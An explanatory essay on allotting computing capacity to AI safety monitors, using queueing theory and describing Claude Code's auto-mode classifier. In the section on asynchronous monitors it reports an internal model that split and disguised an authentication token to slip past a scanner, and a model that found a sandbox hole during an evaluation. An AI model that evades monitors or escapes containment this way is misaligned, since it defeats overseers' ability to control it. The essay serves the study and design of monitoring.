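# Dedicated or shared computing capacity for AI safety monitors

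## Safety monitors and the ways to allot them computing capacity

Companies that develop large AI models run them on accelerators, chips such as GPUs that do the heavy arithmetic. They use the same accelerators to answer customers' requests, train new models and check the models for unsafe behaviour. A monitor is a program, often itself an AI model, that checks a model's inputs, reasoning, outputs or actions while that model is in use. An evaluation is a planned test of a model's abilities or behaviour, which the developer runs as a batch of jobs. Monitors and evaluations together make up the developer's oversight work.

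Safety monitoring needs chips that other parts of the company also want. A developer can reserve accelerators for monitoring, in which case some will stand idle whenever there is little to check. Or monitoring can draw on a pool shared with all other work, in which case it may not get enough capacity when the pool runs low. The amounts are large enough to matter. OpenAI put the compute overhead of its new safety monitoring at about 20 per cent, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Telephone companies faced the same choice a century ago, and operators of data networks and computing clusters faced it later. Most of the evidence comes from those systems, since very few people have taken measurements on safety monitors.

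### One action, from proposal to verdict

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes monitoring as a way to prevent harm. The monitor detects a mistake or an unauthorised action and triggers an automatic safeguard or a review by a person. Monitoring matters most for agents, which are models that work through a task on their own by running commands, browsing the web or calling other programs. The monitor is now commonly a large language model that reviews the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

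By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks its user to approve each command that could change something. Users accept 93 per cent of these prompts, and after a while many stop reading them. In "auto mode", a monitor decides whether to approve commands instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps each command then goes through.

In one example from the company's own incident log, a user asks the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, selects some by a pattern in their names and proposes a command to delete them. The system first applies fixed rules, which need no AI model. These rules allow actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file or searching for text, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse. Deleting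 branches on a server fits neither rule, so the command goes to a classifier, a separate AI model.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removes tool outputs because an attacker could have planted instructions in them. The classifier then works in two stages. In the first, a fast pass, it produces a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. A command that clears this pass runs at once. If the fast pass flags a command, the classifier goes over the same record again and reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the fast pass flagged 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones, and the reasoning stage reduced the share wrongly blocked to 0.4 per cent. The reasoning stage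 uses more computing capacity than the fast pass, but it runs only on the small fraction of actions that are flagged.

The monitor blocks the deletion of the branches because the request was vague, the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and deletion is irreversible. The agent is told why and can look for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in one session, the system stops the agent and asks the user to step in. If no user is available, it ends the process.

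Demand for this kind of monitoring is uneven. An agent may spend ten minutes reading files, which requires no work from the classifier, and then issue a series of shell commands that each need a check. If the agent delegates part of the job to other agents, the classifier runs when the work is handed over, when the results come back, and whenever those agents take actions that need checking. A check may take anywhere from a single token to a page of reasoning. Other developers use more layers of monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a sequence that runs from probes of a model's internal activations to human responders.

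### How long a check can wait

Claude Code's classifier is a synchronous monitor, which means it must return a verdict before the action or output it checks can proceed. If the classifier has to queue for an accelerator, the agent must wait too. A single two-second wait is hardly noticeable, but an agent that waits that long for each of three hundred checks in an afternoon loses ten minutes.

The reason to accept such delays is that a later review cannot prevent some kinds of harm. *Blocking live failures with synchronous monitors* uses "live failures" to mean actions whose effects are rapid and hard to recover from, such as deleting a database or sending a password to a stranger. A verdict that arrives five minutes afterwards can at best help with the clean-up. The post expresses uncertainty about how much of the total risk comes from live failures, and so about how much priority synchronous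 monitoring deserves. If most harm builds up slowly, only a small part of monitoring needs an accelerator within seconds, and the rest can wait its turn.

An asynchronous monitor reviews actions or outputs after they have gone ahead, and some misbehaviour only becomes visible then. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a kind of password, in the code. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them and rejoined them while the program ran, so the code the scanner checked never contained the whole token. According to OpenAI, each step like this can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. The company responded with a monitor that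 reviews the whole sequence as it develops and can pause the session.

A monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions can run a few minutes behind the agent instead of holding up every step. The longer the delay, the further the agent gets before it is paused, so the acceptable delay depends on what the agent could do in that time. Five minutes matters little if the agent drafts documents in a closed folder, but is a long time if it has the credentials for a company's servers.

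Evaluations can wait longest. Starting a test a few hours later usually doesn't change the result, and its real deadline is the decision that depends on it, such as whether to release a model. Once evaluations start, however, they occupy their accelerators for a long time. OpenAI concluded that evaluation tasks should run as long as tasks in real use, which for its long-running models may last hours, days or even weeks. In one internal evaluation, the model worked for an hour before it found a hole in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. A developer who stops such a test halfway loses the work done so far, unless the test has saved its state.

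Evaluations can wait for computing capacity, but they can't replace monitors. OpenAI's existing tests missed the new model's unwanted behaviour. The company discovered it during limited, monitored internal use, then built new evaluations from those incidents. A shortage of monitoring capacity would therefore eventually make the evaluations worse too.

### Circuits and packets

A traditional telephone exchange works by circuit switching. When a caller dials, the exchange sets up a path to the other telephone and holds it until either person hangs up. Nobody else can use that path, even when both people are silent. If no path is free, the caller hears a busy signal. So a call can fail for lack of capacity only at the start, and other calls cannot slow it down once it is connected.

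This suits speech fairly well but computers badly. A person at a terminal in the 1970s sent a line of text, waited, read the answer and thought for a while, so a circuit would have stood empty for most of that time. Kleinrock (1978), in *Principles and Lessons in Packet Communications*, calls such users "bursty" because their peak demand is many times their average demand. Together, a large number of them make a fairly smooth load, because some are sending while others are thinking. Kleinrock, who worked on the early American data networks as an engineer, compares the idle circuit to a private car, which is parked perhaps 90 per cent of the time but which people buy anyway for the convenience. How much idleness people accept depends on what the idle thing costs. They own pencils that they hardly use, but very few own a jet, and accelerators are much closer to jets in this respect.

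The alternative is packet switching. Baran (1964), in *On Distributed Communications*, developed an early design at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He mainly wanted a network that would survive a nuclear attack, but he also argued that it would be more economical to plan for the average demand of all users together than to give each user a channel big enough for their own peak. In his design, the first station collects a user's data into standard blocks of perhaps 1,024 bits and puts an address on each. Every station along the way stores the block briefly and sends it on over the best available link. Blocks from many users share the same line, so when one user sends nothing, others can use the capacity.

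Baran acknowledged that lines stay full only if traffic is waiting to use them, which requires storage and causes delay. He found, however, that a little storage at each station was enough to get most of the benefit. His network also limited incoming traffic when it was busy, so a station that could send 1.5 million bits a second into a quiet network might be limited to 0.5 million in a crowded one. In later packet networks, a switch with a full memory drops packets, and the sender has to detect the loss and send them again.

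Kleinrock points out that a user who leases or dials a line can put definite figures on its speed, delay, reliability and cost, while a user who joins a packet network gives up that certainty and has only probabilities.

A safety check is much more like a packet than a telephone call, because it is short, comes at irregular times, and can tolerate some delay. But a developer could also apply the telephone method by starting an agent's session only when enough monitoring capacity is free to cover the whole session. A shortage would then stop new sessions from starting instead of causing missed checks partway through. The argument from smoothing works when users have their bursts at different times, but monitors follow the traffic they check, so they are likely to be busiest when customers are.

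### Ten accelerators, four arrangements

Suppose a developer owns ten accelerators, each of which handles one job at a time. Forty safety checks arrive in an average minute and each takes three seconds. That makes 120 seconds of work per minute, enough to keep two accelerators busy. Customers send 36 requests a minute at ten seconds each, enough to keep another six busy. Offered load is the average number of servers (here, accelerators) that arriving work would keep busy if none of it had to wait. It is two for the safety checks and six for the customer requests, or eight in total. Utilisation is the share of available capacity that is doing work over a period, which here is eight accelerators out of ten, or 80 per cent.

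Average demand is eight accelerators, so ten are enough on average, but demand varies. At one moment there may be four checks and nine requests, making thirteen jobs for ten accelerators. Three jobs must then wait, and the way capacity is allotted determines which ones.

**Dedicated capacity** is capacity that only one kind of work may use, even when it is idle. If the developer gives three accelerators to the monitors and seven to the customers, then with four checks and nine requests, one check and two requests wait. Jobs can also wait when there are enough accelerators for all of them. With one check and nine requests, two requests wait while two of the monitors' accelerators are idle. With five checks and four requests, two checks wait while three of the customers' accelerators are idle.

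**A guaranteed share** is a minimum amount of capacity that a workload gets on demand and that others may borrow while it is idle. If the monitors are guaranteed three accelerators and the customers seven, the outcome at the crowded moment is the same as before, but neither side has to wait while an accelerator is idle. The difficulty is reclaiming borrowed capacity. A customer's request finishes in ten seconds, so a check that finds its accelerator on loan will not wait long. If the borrower were a training run lasting weeks, the guarantee would be worth little unless the developer could interrupt the run.

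**Priority with preemption** puts one kind of work ahead of the other. Preemption means stopping a running job so that a more urgent one can use its capacity. If checks rank first, all four run and three requests wait. No check waits unless there are more than ten at once. Interrupted requests must start again or resume from a saved state. A developer could instead rank customer requests first, in which case nine requests and one check run while three checks wait.

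**A shared pool** is capacity that any kind of work may use when it is free. In its simplest form, it serves jobs in order of arrival, so the last three to arrive wait, whatever they are. If nine customer requests arrive just before the four checks, three checks wait, and if the checks arrive first, three customer requests wait.

| Arrangement | 4 checks, 9 requests | 1 check, 9 requests | 5 checks, 4 requests |
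|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated capacity (3 and 7) | 1 check and 2 requests wait | 2 requests wait | 2 checks wait |
| Guaranteed shares (3 and 7) | 1 check and 2 requests wait | nobody waits | nobody waits |
| Priority with preemption, checks first | 3 requests wait | nobody waits | nobody waits |
| First-come shared pool | the last 3 to arrive wait | nobody waits | nobody waits |

*Who waits for ten accelerators. The entries for guaranteed shares assume that borrowed accelerators come back at once.*

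Utilisation is 80 per cent in all four cases, provided that every job eventually finishes and none has to restart. Splitting up the accelerators lengthens waits but does not in itself lower utilisation. Utilisation falls when the developer buys more accelerators to shorten the waits again.

### What a starved monitor looks like

Starvation occurs when a workload gets so little capacity, for so long, that it no longer does its job. It is a more serious problem than the nuisance of a check that arrives a second late. Suppose that customer requests take priority and a busy period leaves the monitors with one accelerator, which can handle twenty checks a minute when forty are arriving. The accelerator can't keep up, so the system must compromise in one of three ways.

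The verdicts can come late. If the monitor is asynchronous, the agents keep working while the backlog grows by twenty checks a minute. After ten minutes there are 200 checks in the queue, and a new one will wait another ten minutes. If the monitor is synchronous, the backlog limits itself because agents propose nothing further while they wait for a verdict, but their work stalls. Eventually a check will time out, and the system needs a rule for that. It can fail open, which means letting the action proceed, or fail closed, which means stopping it. A shortage of chips then leads to unchecked actions if the monitor fails open and angry customers if it fails closed.

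The developer can instead have the monitor check only half of the actions, picked at random. The twenty checks a minute then fit on the one accelerator, so there is no queue and every verdict is on time. However, a single harmful action has a 50% chance of going through unchecked.

The developer can also use a weaker monitor. A smaller model, or the same one with less room to reason, might need a second and a half per check instead of three seconds, so all forty would fit, but its verdicts would be worse. *Monitoring monitorability*, which OpenAI published in December 2025, found that a weak monitor oversees a strong agent better when it has more computing power for each case, and that the gain is steeper when it can also read the agent's reasoning. The added errors may be false alarms rather than missed dangers. If Anthropic dropped the reasoning stage of its classifier and let the fast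 pass decide, the monitor would catch somewhat more of the dangerous actions but block about twenty times as many harmless ones. Users who get tired of that may well turn the monitor off.

Late verdicts are easy to notice because engineers routinely measure delay and the people waiting complain. Response times can still look excellent when monitors cover less or use a weaker model. A developer who tracks only response times could therefore give its monitors too little computing capacity for months without noticing.

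A developer that promises its monitors a fixed number of accelerators can keep the promise and still leave them short of capacity. Three accelerators are enough for an offered load of two, but if the number of agents doubles, the offered load rises to four and three are too few. Under what conditions does such a guarantee fail, and how many chips must stand idle, and how much other work must wait, to make failure rare?

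## What queueing theory says a separate pool costs

Monitors need spare capacity because their load is uneven, and the amount they need depends on how far the load varies from its average. Queueing theory, which began as a way to plan telephone exchanges, provides formulas for calculating that amount. Nobody seems to have published a test of these formulas on safety monitors, so they apply only to the extent that monitoring jobs fit the formulas' assumptions.

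### Why busy accelerators make checks wait

Take one accelerator that runs one check at a time, in order of arrival. Checks arrive at random moments but at a steady average rate, and most are short while a few are long (the standard assumption is an exponential distribution). If the accelerator is busy for a share ρ of the time, then exactly n checks are running or waiting for a share (1 − ρ)ρⁿ of the time, which makes ρ/(1 − ρ) checks on average. A new arrival has to sit through all of them:

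average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × average length of a check

At 50 per cent utilisation, a check waits as long as one check takes to run. The wait rises to four times that at 80 per cent, nine times at 90 per cent and nineteen times at 95 per cent, so three-second checks wait 3, 12, 27 and 57 seconds respectively. It rises this steeply because an accelerator can't process checks before they arrive and can clear a backlog only in its spare time, which is twelve seconds a minute at 80 per cent utilisation and three seconds at 95 per cent. At 90 per cent utilisation, 6 per cent more traffic is enough to double the wait.

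Several accelerators that share one queue do far better at the same utilisation. The usual model for this case is Erlang C, named after the Danish telephone engineer Agner Krarup Erlang. It gives the chance that a new job finds all s servers busy when the offered load is a:

C(s, a) = (aˢ/s!) / [(1 − a/s) × (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aˢ⁻¹/(s − 1)!) + aˢ/s!]

The average wait is then C/(s − a) job lengths. For ten servers and a load of 8, the formula gives a 41 per cent chance of waiting and an average wait of 0.2 job lengths. With three-second checks, the average wait would be 0.6 seconds, compared with 12 seconds if each of the ten accelerators had its own queue.

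### The square-root rule

Erlang C is awkward to use for planning because it answers the question backwards: it takes the number of servers and returns the wait. A shortcut goes back to Halfin and Whitt's 1981 paper *Heavy-Traffic Limits for Queues with Many Exponential Servers*:

servers needed = a + b√a

The first term covers the average load. The second is a margin for fluctuations, and it contains a square root because fluctuations in random, independent arrivals partly cancel out. If no job ever had to wait, the number of jobs in progress would have mean a and standard deviation √a. A load of 100 typically varies by 10, or 10%, while a load of 10,000 varies by 100, or 1%. The constant b is the number of standard deviations the developer wants the margin to cover.

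Halfin and Whitt proved that if the margin grows in this way, the chance of waiting approaches a fixed value that depends only on b as the system gets larger. It is about 50 per cent for b = 0.5, 22 per cent for b = 1, 2.7 per cent for b = 2 and 0.15 per cent for b = 3. If the margin grows more slowly than the square root, nearly every job eventually has to wait, and if it grows faster, waiting eventually disappears but more servers sit idle. The proof concerns very large systems, but van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in many-server queueing systems*, compared the rule with exact Erlang C results for loads of 10, 100 and 500 and found it was never off by more than one server.

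### A pool of 24 beside a pool of 440

In an invented example, a developer's monitors have an offered load of 16, all its other work has a load of 400, and b = 2. In separate pools, the monitors need 16 + 2 × 4 = 24 servers and the other work needs 400 + 2 × 20 = 440, for a total of 464. A shared pool has a load of 416 and needs 416 + 2 × 20.4, or about 457 servers.

The pooling gain is the capacity saved by serving several workloads from one pool instead of separate pools while keeping the same quality of service. Here it is 7.2 servers before rounding, or 1.6 per cent of the fleet.

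That extra cost is small for the company, but it will look large to whoever manages the monitors' pool. The pool's 24 servers are 67 per cent busy, while the 440 in the shared pool are 91 per cent busy. The shared pool would need only 17 more servers to take in the monitors, seven fewer than they use now. A monitoring team that pays for its own accelerators therefore pays over 40 per cent more for separation. The 1.6 per cent figure describes the same seven servers, and it is the relevant one for deciding whether the company can afford a separate pool.

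Exact Erlang C results are slightly less kind to the small pool.

| Pool | Offered load | Servers by the rule | Utilisation | Chance that a job waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors | 16 | 24 | 67% | 4.3% |
| Other work | 400 | 440 | 91% | 3.0% |
| Everything together | 416 | 457 | 91% | 2.9% |
| One of four monitor pools | 4 | 8 | 50% | 5.9% |

*The square-root rule with b = 2, checked against Erlang C.*

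The developer has to give the monitors a 25th server to reduce the share of their checks that wait to 3 per cent, the same as for everyone else. Separation then requires 8 extra servers, or 1.7 per cent. Even with 24 servers, the 4.3 per cent of checks that wait are delayed on average by only an eighth of the time a check takes, which is less than half a second for a three-second check.

The percentage of extra servers that separate pools need depends much more on the size of the fleet than on these refinements. In the earlier example with ten accelerators, the loads were 2 and 6. For b = 2 the rule gives 15.7 servers for separate pools and 13.7 for a shared one, a difference of 15 per cent. With loads a hundred times as large, the difference is 2.4 per cent. As far as queueing is concerned, a start-up with a dozen accelerators has a real reason to share them, but a company with tens of thousands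 has hardly any. The percentage also depends on how much of the work is monitoring. If the monitors' load were 80 instead of 16, a fifth of the other work, separate pools would need 14 more servers than a shared one, or 2.7 per cent more.

Pooling can save at most the monitors' own margin, b√a, because the checking itself takes the same capacity however large the pool is. In the example, the checking takes 16 servers and the margin is 8, so the actual saving of 7.2 servers is already close to the limit.

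Separation could require more extra servers if the monitors are also separated from each other. A developer may have one monitor for users' inputs, another for outputs, a third for agents' commands and a fourth that reads whole sessions, each a different model with its own accelerators. If each has a load of 4, each needs 4 + 2 × 2 = 8 servers, so the monitors need 32 in total instead of 24. The margin doubles from 8 to 16, because splitting a load into k equal pools multiplies the margin by √k. Separation then takes 15 more servers than one pool for everything, or 3.3 per cent of the fleet. The exact figure is again higher. With 8 servers in each pool, 5.9 per cent of checks wait, and keeping that to 3 per cent takes 9 servers in each, which raises the difference to 19 servers, or 4.2 per cent.

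Separating monitors from customers therefore loses less efficiency than going on to split the monitors into several separate pools. A developer who wants dedicated capacity should probably set up one pool for all the monitors to share.

### When both demands rise together

All these savings assume that the two loads fluctuate independently, which is doubtful for monitors because they follow the traffic they check.

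Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues give a more general form of the rule that doesn't depend on random arrivals: the servers needed are the average demand plus b standard deviations of demand. For two workloads in one pool, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of their total is

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2rσ₁σ₂

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two standard deviations and r is the correlation between the demands. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall in perfect step. In the example σ₁ is 4 and σ₂ is 20.

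| Correlation r | Servers for one pool | Pooling gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 456.8 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 460.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 462.6 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 464.0 | 0 |

*Pooling gain for loads of 16 and 400 with b = 2.*

At r = 1, the standard deviations add up to 24, and the shared pool needs exactly as many servers as the two separate pools combined, because both workloads peak together and neither has spare capacity when the other needs it.

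If a monitor must check every output, its demand follows customer traffic with a lag of a few seconds. The lag and the random lengths of jobs keep the two demands somewhat independent over a second or two, but over an hour they move together. The correlation therefore depends on how much of the fluctuation comes from customers arriving in waves. If overall traffic has a standard deviation of 20 per cent around its average, on top of the random noise, and checks rise and fall with it, the correlation is about 0.6 and the pooling gain is 3.8 servers in a fleet that would then need about 590. With a standard deviation of 50 per cent, the correlation is 0.9 and the gain is less than 2 servers. Demand from monitors that check only some kinds of traffic, or that can postpone their work until night, would be less correlated with customer traffic, so the gain from sharing would be larger.

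In the same calculation, swings of 20 per cent raise the number of servers customers need from 440 to about 565. A developer who applied the plain square-root rule would therefore be 125 servers short, far more than the seven that pooling saves. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues cite a growing number of studies of service systems in which demand varied much more than the random-arrivals model predicts, and they warn that the plain rule then leaves a system short of capacity. With a margin of two standard deviations, demand exceeds capacity about 2 per cent of the time. If swings last for hours, that time comes in long stretches, and the queue grows until demand falls below capacity again.

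Suppose that in such a wave customer traffic rises by 12 per cent, to a load of 448, and checks rise in proportion, to 17.9. A shared pool then has work for 466 servers but only 457 of them, so its queue grows without limit. Checks wait in that queue with everything else unless the developer gives them priority. If the monitors have their own 24 servers, they slow down only a little. The share of checks that wait rises from 4.3 to 12 per cent, and the waits still last a fraction of a second. The small pool's low utilisation, which can look wasteful, lets it absorb up to 50 per cent more load before its queue grows without limit, compared with 10 per cent for the shared pool.

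Dedicated servers protect monitors from growth in other workloads, but a shared pool copes better when only monitoring becomes more demanding, for example because a new monitor reasons at greater length. If the monitoring load rises from 16 to 20, the chance of waiting in the shared pool rises from 3 to about 5 per cent. On 24 dedicated servers it rises to 30 per cent. At a load of 24, the dedicated servers can't keep up and their queue grows without limit.

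### What counts as a server

The formulas treat a server as something that handles one job at a time, like a telephone line. An accelerator that runs a language model handles many requests at once. How many depends on its memory, because it has to keep a working record of each request's text. For its simulation of AI hardware, *inference-fleet-sim* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that one A100, an older Nvidia chip, has room for 128 requests of up to about 8,000 tokens, or 16 of up to about 65,000. In the formulas, "server" then means the room for one request.

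A load of 16 might therefore fit on a single accelerator with a hundred slots to spare. The cost of a separate pool then comes mostly from rounding up to a whole accelerator. Leaving slots empty does make the monitor faster. *FleetOpt* (2026), a method for planning such fleets, estimates that an A100 running a 70-billion-parameter model needs 8 milliseconds per step plus 0.65 for each slot in use. A step takes 24 milliseconds with 24 slots in use and 91 with 128. A monitor on a lightly filled accelerator would therefore write its verdict almost four times as fast as on a full one. Erlang C leaves out this effect because its servers always work at the same speed.

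According to *FleetOpt*, large pools almost always have a free slot and negligible queueing delays, so the planner simply caps utilisation. Chen and colleagues use a cap of 85 per cent. That is reasonable for a load of 400 but risky for a small one. Monitors with a load of 16 would get only 19 servers, and 37 per cent of their checks would have to wait. If the monitors were split into four pools of 5 servers each, 55 per cent of checks would wait. A company that holds every team to the same utilisation target would thus unintentionally give its monitors too little capacity.

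Separate pools can even need fewer accelerators than a shared one if each is sized for its own work. Chen and colleagues simulated chat traffic of 100 requests a second, most of them short. A single pool, with every slot large enough for the longest request, needed 14 accelerators. When they sent requests of up to 4,096 tokens to a separate pool with smaller slots, each accelerator there could run sixteen times as many requests at once, and 8 accelerators were enough. When the split was at 512 tokens, too much traffic stayed in the long pool, and the fleet needed 15. Whether monitors would benefit depends on what they read. A check of one command may be short, but a monitor that reviews a whole session needs some of the largest slots.

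### Short checks behind long jobs

Two groups of 10 and 8 telephone lines should block fewer calls when combined into one group of 18. Telephone engineers had assumed this, but Smith and Whitt (1981), in *Resource Sharing for Efficiency in Traffic Systems*, gave the first general proof, both for systems that turn calls away and for systems that make them wait. They call it crucial that calls in both groups have the same distribution of lengths. If the distributions differ, combining the groups can make service worse.

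For example, suppose one accelerator receives a check every second, on average, and each check takes half a second. Another receives an evaluation every two hours, and each evaluation takes an hour. Each accelerator is busy half the time, and a check waits half a second on average. If the two accelerators instead share one queue and take jobs in order of arrival, then whenever an evaluation is running, a second has a one in three chance of arriving before the first finishes. The two evaluations then occupy both accelerators for half an hour on average, while 1,800 checks build up in the queue.

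Pooling can lengthen the average wait even when the difference in length is less extreme. *To Pool or Not to Pool in Call Centers* (van Dijk and van der Sluis, 2008) gives an example with two agents, one for one-minute calls and one for ten-minute calls. Fifty short calls and five long ones arrive per hour, so each agent is busy 83 per cent of the time. With separate queues, short calls wait an average of 2.5 minutes and long calls 25. If the agents share a single queue, all calls wait an average of 6.15 minutes. Long calls then wait much less, but the wait more than doubles for short calls, which make up 91 per cent of the total, and the average over all calls rises from 4.55 minutes to 6.15.

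They explain the result with two factors. Pooling two equal servers multiplies the average wait by ρ/(1 + ρ), which is always less than a half. Mixing two kinds of call, one lasting k times as long as the other, multiplies the wait by (k + 1)²/4k if both kinds bring the same amount of work. For k = 10 that is a factor of three, which more than cancels the gain from pooling. With two servers, both kinds of call benefit only if k is 3 or less, and the average wait improves only up to about k = 5. A Bell Labs paper, *Sharing Servers in Non-Markovian Queueing Systems with Delay Objectives* (1988), likewise finds sharing efficient as long as job lengths do not differ too much.

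The effect is smaller in larger groups. With 30 agents on each side and a load of 80 per cent, short calls do about equally well whether the groups are separate or combined. At 90 per cent, they still wait almost twice as long in the combined group. But with 50 agents on each side, these waits are only two or three seconds, so callers wouldn't mind if they doubled.

For a fleet of 457 servers, the harm from sharing depends on what the other work is. The following estimates are rough and use the same kind of approximation as van Dijk and van der Sluis. If the load of 400 consists of ten-second customer requests, the 3 per cent of checks that have to wait do so for about a quarter of a second, which is slightly better than in a pool of their own. If it consists of hour-long jobs, about as many checks wait, but for nearly a minute and a half. Just as many servers are free on average in the second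 case, but once the pool is full it stays full for much longer, because the jobs take so long to finish. Sharing with customers' short requests is therefore mostly harmless to monitors in normal times, but sharing with long evaluations or training runs harms them unless checks can jump the queue.

Chen and colleagues suspect that such approximations are too optimistic for AI agents, whose requests can last from ten seconds to five minutes. They simulated a fleet of 24 H100s, a newer Nvidia chip, that was only about 30 per cent busy. The fleet was adequate according to the standard formula, but in the simulation the slowest 1 per cent of requests waited at least 1,052 milliseconds for their first token, just over the target of 1,000, because a few very long requests occupied their slots for so long. With 2 accelerators reserved for short requests and 23 for long ones, that figure fell to 17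 milliseconds for short requests and 147 for long ones, at 4 per cent more cost.

A second experiment in the same paper weakens the case for separate pools. It simulated sending requests to the same 25 accelerators either by length or at random. The slowest 1 per cent of requests took at least 495 milliseconds when sorted by length and at least 292 when assigned at random, so mixing did better. Chen and colleagues call the random method brittle, because a change in the mix of requests could make it perform worse. The workload was also synthetic. The simulation shows that waits can be long even when utilisation is low, but not how often separate pools are the best solution.

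### Jobs that need many accelerators at once

A telephone call uses one line, but a large training run may need hundreds of accelerators at once, and an evaluation of a large model may need eight or more. In a first-come, first-served queue, a job that needs more servers than are free blocks every job behind it. If it needs fifteen servers and only ten are free, those ten stand idle until five more become available, even if the next job needs just one.

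Baccelli, Olliaro and colleagues (2026) calculate this loss of capacity in *The Multiserver-Job Stochastic Recurrence Equation for Cloud Computing Performance Evaluation*. In one of their examples, 20 servers receive jobs that need 1, 2, 5, 10 or 15 servers each. If no server ever stood idle while jobs waited, the system could handle 2.11 jobs per unit of time. With blocking, it handles 1.81 when job lengths vary moderately and 1.50 when they vary a lot. In the second case, the queue grows without end once jobs arrive faster than this, although utilisation never gets much above 70 per cent. A shared pool with such jobs cannot come near the 91 per cent utilisation that the square-root rule gives.

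Another of their examples, with 256 servers, is closer to a monitor's situation. In it, 999 out of 1,000 jobs need one server for one second, and the remaining job needs all 256 for an average of 40 seconds. At half the highest arrival rate that the system can sustain, the servers are about 45 per cent busy and the average job waits 36 seconds, almost entirely because of the large jobs. By the square-root rule, the small jobs would hardly wait if they had 17 servers to themselves.

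These results hold for queues that serve jobs strictly in order of arrival. Baccelli and colleagues chose that rule because mathematicians can analyse it and it gives a baseline for better rules. Real clusters often run small jobs in the gaps, which recovers some of the lost capacity, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

A developer can also combine a separate pool with some sharing. Van Dijk and van der Sluis tried an arrangement in which each kind of call kept its own agent, but a one-minute call could go to the other agent whenever no ten-minute call was waiting there. Ten-minute calls could not switch agents. The short calls then waited 1.8 minutes, less than with separate agents (2.5) or a common queue (6.15), while the long calls waited 25.2 minutes instead of 25. For monitors, a developer would reserve a small pool that no long job may enter and let checks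 run on customers' accelerators when the pool is full. The pool could then be smaller than 24, since it would no longer have to cover the monitors' rarest peaks alone, although sharing helps least when customer demand is also at its peak.

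## How priority, guaranteed shares and held-back capacity protect urgent work

If monitors' checks can overflow from their own small pool onto customers' accelerators, the developer needs a rule for which work runs first there. Engineers have long used rules that fall between full separation and full sharing. These rules leave fewer chips idle than a separate pool does, but each can still leave the monitors without enough capacity under conditions that the theory identifies fairly exactly.

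### Checks at the head of the queue

The simplest rule is that a free server always takes the most urgent job next. Cobham (1954), in *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems*, calculated how long each class of job then waits, with the example of urgent messages that overtake routine ones on a crowded channel. Jobs arrive at random, and a job that has started runs to its end. Let ρ₁ be the share of one server's time that urgent work needs, ρ₂ the share that all other work needs, and W₀ the average time an arriving job must wait for the job already running. With two classes, the average waits are:

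urgent work: W₀ / (1 − ρ₁)

other work: W₀ / [(1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂)]

Suppose an accelerator is busy 95 per cent of the time, 15 per cent with monitors and 80 per cent with other work, and all job lengths follow the same exponential distribution. When a new job arrives, there is a 95 per cent chance that another is running. Because lengths are exponential, the running job has on average a full mean job length left, however long it has already run. W₀, the average time a new arrival waits for the running job to finish, is therefore 0.95 times the mean job length.

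| Order of service | Checks wait | Other work waits |
|---|---|---|
| Checks first | 1.1 | 22 |
| Order of arrival | 19 | 19 |
| Checks last | 95 | 4.8 |

*Average waits in job lengths on one accelerator at 95 per cent utilisation.*

If a job takes three seconds, a check waits about three seconds when it has top priority, 57 seconds when jobs run in order of arrival, and almost five minutes when it has the lowest priority. The accelerator is equally busy in all three cases, so giving checks priority protects them without extra idle capacity.

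Giving checks priority makes other work wait longer. Kleinrock (1965) proved in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines* that the sum of each class's average wait multiplied by its share of the load is the same for every order of service in a large family. In the example, the sum is 18.05 each time: 0.15 × 1.12 + 0.80 × 22.35 with checks first, and 0.15 × 95 + 0.80 × 4.75 with checks last. Virtamo's *Priority queues* adds that when all classes have the same average job length, the average number of jobs in the queue doesn't change either. In the example, that number is about 18, and priority changes only which jobs are waiting.

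Because the law weights waits by load, favouring a small class adds little to the waits of other jobs. Giving the monitors priority shortens each check's wait by 18 job lengths and adds only 3.4 to each other job's wait. Ranking the monitors last is a much worse trade, since it saves each other job 14 job lengths but adds 76 to each check's wait.

Giving checks priority reduces the average wait per job if checks are shorter than other jobs. With three-second checks and ten-second requests at the same loads, jobs served in order of arrival wait an average of 169 seconds. If checks go first, they wait an average of 10 seconds and requests wait 199, and the average over all jobs falls to 126. The total wait weighted by load is still unchanged.

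Edsger Dijkstra's note *On Kleinrock's Theorem* lists the conditions for the law: no server stands idle while a job waits, the order of service doesn't affect when jobs arrive or how long they take, and nobody interrupts a running job. AI agents probably break the second condition. An agent waiting for a synchronous verdict sends no further requests, so delaying its check also reduces the traffic that follows. The exact trade-off will therefore differ from the formula, but putting a check ahead of other work still makes that work wait.

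### When being first is not enough

In Cobham's model, even the most urgent check has to wait for the running job to finish. This hardly matters if that job is a ten-second request, but if the other work on the accelerator consists of hour-long evaluations, top-priority checks wait 56 minutes on average.

Preemption removes this delay. In the example with equal job lengths, it cuts the average wait of a check from 1.1 job lengths to 0.18, while the delay to other work rises only from 22.4 to 22.5. These figures assume that interrupted jobs resume where they stopped. If they have to start again, the repeated work adds to the load, and at 95 per cent utilisation only 5 per cent of capacity is free to absorb it.

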